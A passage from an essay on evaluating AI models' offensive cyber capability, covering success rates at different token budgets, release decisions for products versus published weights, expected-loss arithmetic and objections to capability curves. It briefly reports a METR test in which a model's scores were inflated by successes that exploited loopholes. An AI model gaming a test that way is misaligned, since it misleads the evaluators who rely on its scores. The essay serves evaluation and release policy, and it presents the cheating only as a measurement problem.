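The last column shows the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At product settings, that is $6 / 0.30 = $20 per success, the lowest of any setting, even though the large budget succeeds almost twice as often. OpenAI recommends reporting this figure because a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. But the figure gives the cost of breaking into a particular network only if each new attempt on it has the same chance of success. If the 12% means that the model always succeeds against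 12 networks in 100 and always fails against the other 88, spending another $25 on one of those 88 will not break into it.

The 30% score should guide the decision on whether to release the product, because customers would get the model with those tools, caps and safeguards. The score is below 50%, so the policy allows the release, but only for as long as the restrictions work. The developer should have skilled testers try to get around them, and should watch for customers who spread an attack over several accounts. The policy considers only a single attempt, but two independent attempts at 30% would succeed at least once 51% of the time, for $12. Counting one attempt is fair if a failure usually alerts the network's owner. Otherwise the policy should account for several.

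**Publishing the weights.** The relevant score here is 58%, because the developer could no longer enforce a usage cap or stop anyone from removing the refusals. This is above the threshold, so the developer should keep the weights private. If the score comes from 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. The chance that the true rate is under 50% would be a poor reason to publish, since the rate could as easily be 66%. With 400 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 63%. If the score is still rising at 50 million tokens, 58% is a lower bound.

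**Claiming human-level skill** requires the 12% score and a human baseline collected under the same limits. If security professionals succeed 40% of the time under those limits, the model is clearly worse than they are. Comparing their 40% with the model's 58% would mix a difference in skill with a difference in resources.

Attacking with the model may still be cheaper. If a professional's working day costs $800, each human success costs $2,000, 20 times as much as a success by the model with its large budget. METR points out that this kind of cost comparison still works when AI systems outperform people at every level of spending, while some other human comparisons do not.

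### What each mistake would cost

The developer can mistakenly release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Holding back a safe model costs revenue and deprives security teams of a tool for finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI warns that testers who allow an attacker too large a budget may overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

Let *p* be the probability that a certain release would be dangerous, *M* the loss from missing the danger, and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Holding back is better when

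*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 million for either kind of release. Missing a danger in the product costs $200 million, because the developer can withdraw the product once it notices the harm. Missing one in published weights costs $4,950 million, because nobody can recall them. The developer should then hold back the product if *p* is above 20%, and the weights if *p* is above 1%. The table gives the expected losses in millions of dollars.

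| Probability of danger | Release the product | Publish the weights | Hold back either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 247.5 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 990 | 40 |
| 40% | 80 | 1,980 | 30 |

At 5%, the developer should release the product and keep the weights private, even if it thinks the two releases are equally likely to be dangerous. In practice, *p* would usually be higher for the weights because their users face fewer restrictions.

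The answer also depends on the estimated losses, which are much harder to know than a test score. If missing a danger in the product would cost $950 million instead of $200 million, the cutoff falls from 20% to 5%. The formula treats danger as all or nothing and puts a price on harms that may include deaths. It is useful mainly because it makes developers state how much worse they consider one mistake than the other. The International Network's guidance similarly suggests average accuracy for measuring typical performance but worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

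### Objections to capability curves

Publishing several scores could make it easier to avoid a decision. The developer in the example could quote the 30% in public and delay acting on the 58% by repeatedly asking for another run. AISI and Irregular have warned that such scores can be far apart. AISI writes that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold.

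The remedy is to set a rule for the curve before testing starts. The rule could forbid publishing the weights if the model scores 50% or more at any cost up to $100 per attempt, or if its score at $100 is above 40% and still rising. The developer would then have to act before the curve levels off. A single score also needs a rule, but a developer without one can make excuses more easily with a curve.

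A curve of scores against tokens also leaves out the effects of tools and human skill. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so a better one might have changed the height and shape of their curves. The three invented scores come from settings that differ in tools and safeguards as well as budget, so a line through them would not isolate the effect of a larger budget.

Some of the apparent difference between scaffolds comes from the budget. *Benchmarks as Software* raised the time limits on Terminal-Bench tasks by up to 32 times and found that the gap between scaffolds came mostly from the time allowed. To show the differences that remain, evaluators can publish a separate curve for each important setup, much as ARC Prize reports two scores for each model. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to include at least one run of its models in Codex, so that no assessment rests only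 on a bare interface that few customers would use.

Human skill is harder to plot on an axis. METR suggests that spending should ideally include every cost, such as running experiments, and an evaluator could add the wages of any expert an attacker would need. But some experts would refuse to help a criminal at any price, and a novice may not know which expert to hire. Evaluators still need trials with people to measure what users without expert help could do.

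Using more tokens doesn't always mean more ability, either. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. High scores can also come from cheating. In a METR test cited by OpenAI, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that exploited loopholes. Evaluators therefore have to read the logs at every point on a curve before treating a rise in score as a gain in ability.

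The most practical objection is expense, but a curve rarely requires a full set of runs at each budget. Evaluators can get the points at lower limits for almost no extra expense by rescoring finished runs, as *Beyond Success Rate* does. The point at the highest limit still needs real runs. One model in that study had run under a low limit, and its results gave little evidence of what it could do with a higher one.

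Evaluators can also make fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the score estimates. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires more data before stopping, because one rare success may be what the evaluator most needs to see. Each benchmark run was short, and the tool does not shorten individual runs, so the savings on long agent tasks could be smaller.

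The remaining cost is small compared with the losses in the invented example. Suppose the developer starts with a 5% probability that publishing the weights would be dangerous. A small-budget test gives a high score to only 20% of dangerous models and to 2% of safe ones. A low score would reduce the probability from 5% to 4.1%, still well above the 1% cutoff. A large-budget test gives a high score to 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A low score on that test would reduce the probability from 5% to 0.6%, and the developer could publish. A high score would raise the probability from 5% to 32%.

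Without the large-budget test, the developer's best choice is to hold back the weights, at an expected loss of $47.5 million. The test reduces the expected loss to $29.5 million, a benefit of $18 million. It costs $23,200 (400 attempts at $58 each), so it would be worth paying for even if the benefit were only a hundredth as large.

Scores at several settings are harder to get from trials with human participants. The laboratory trial with novices was slow and expensive, and evaluators could not repeat a trial like it at five levels of time, training and model access for each new model. They would have to choose one or two settings relevant to the decision.
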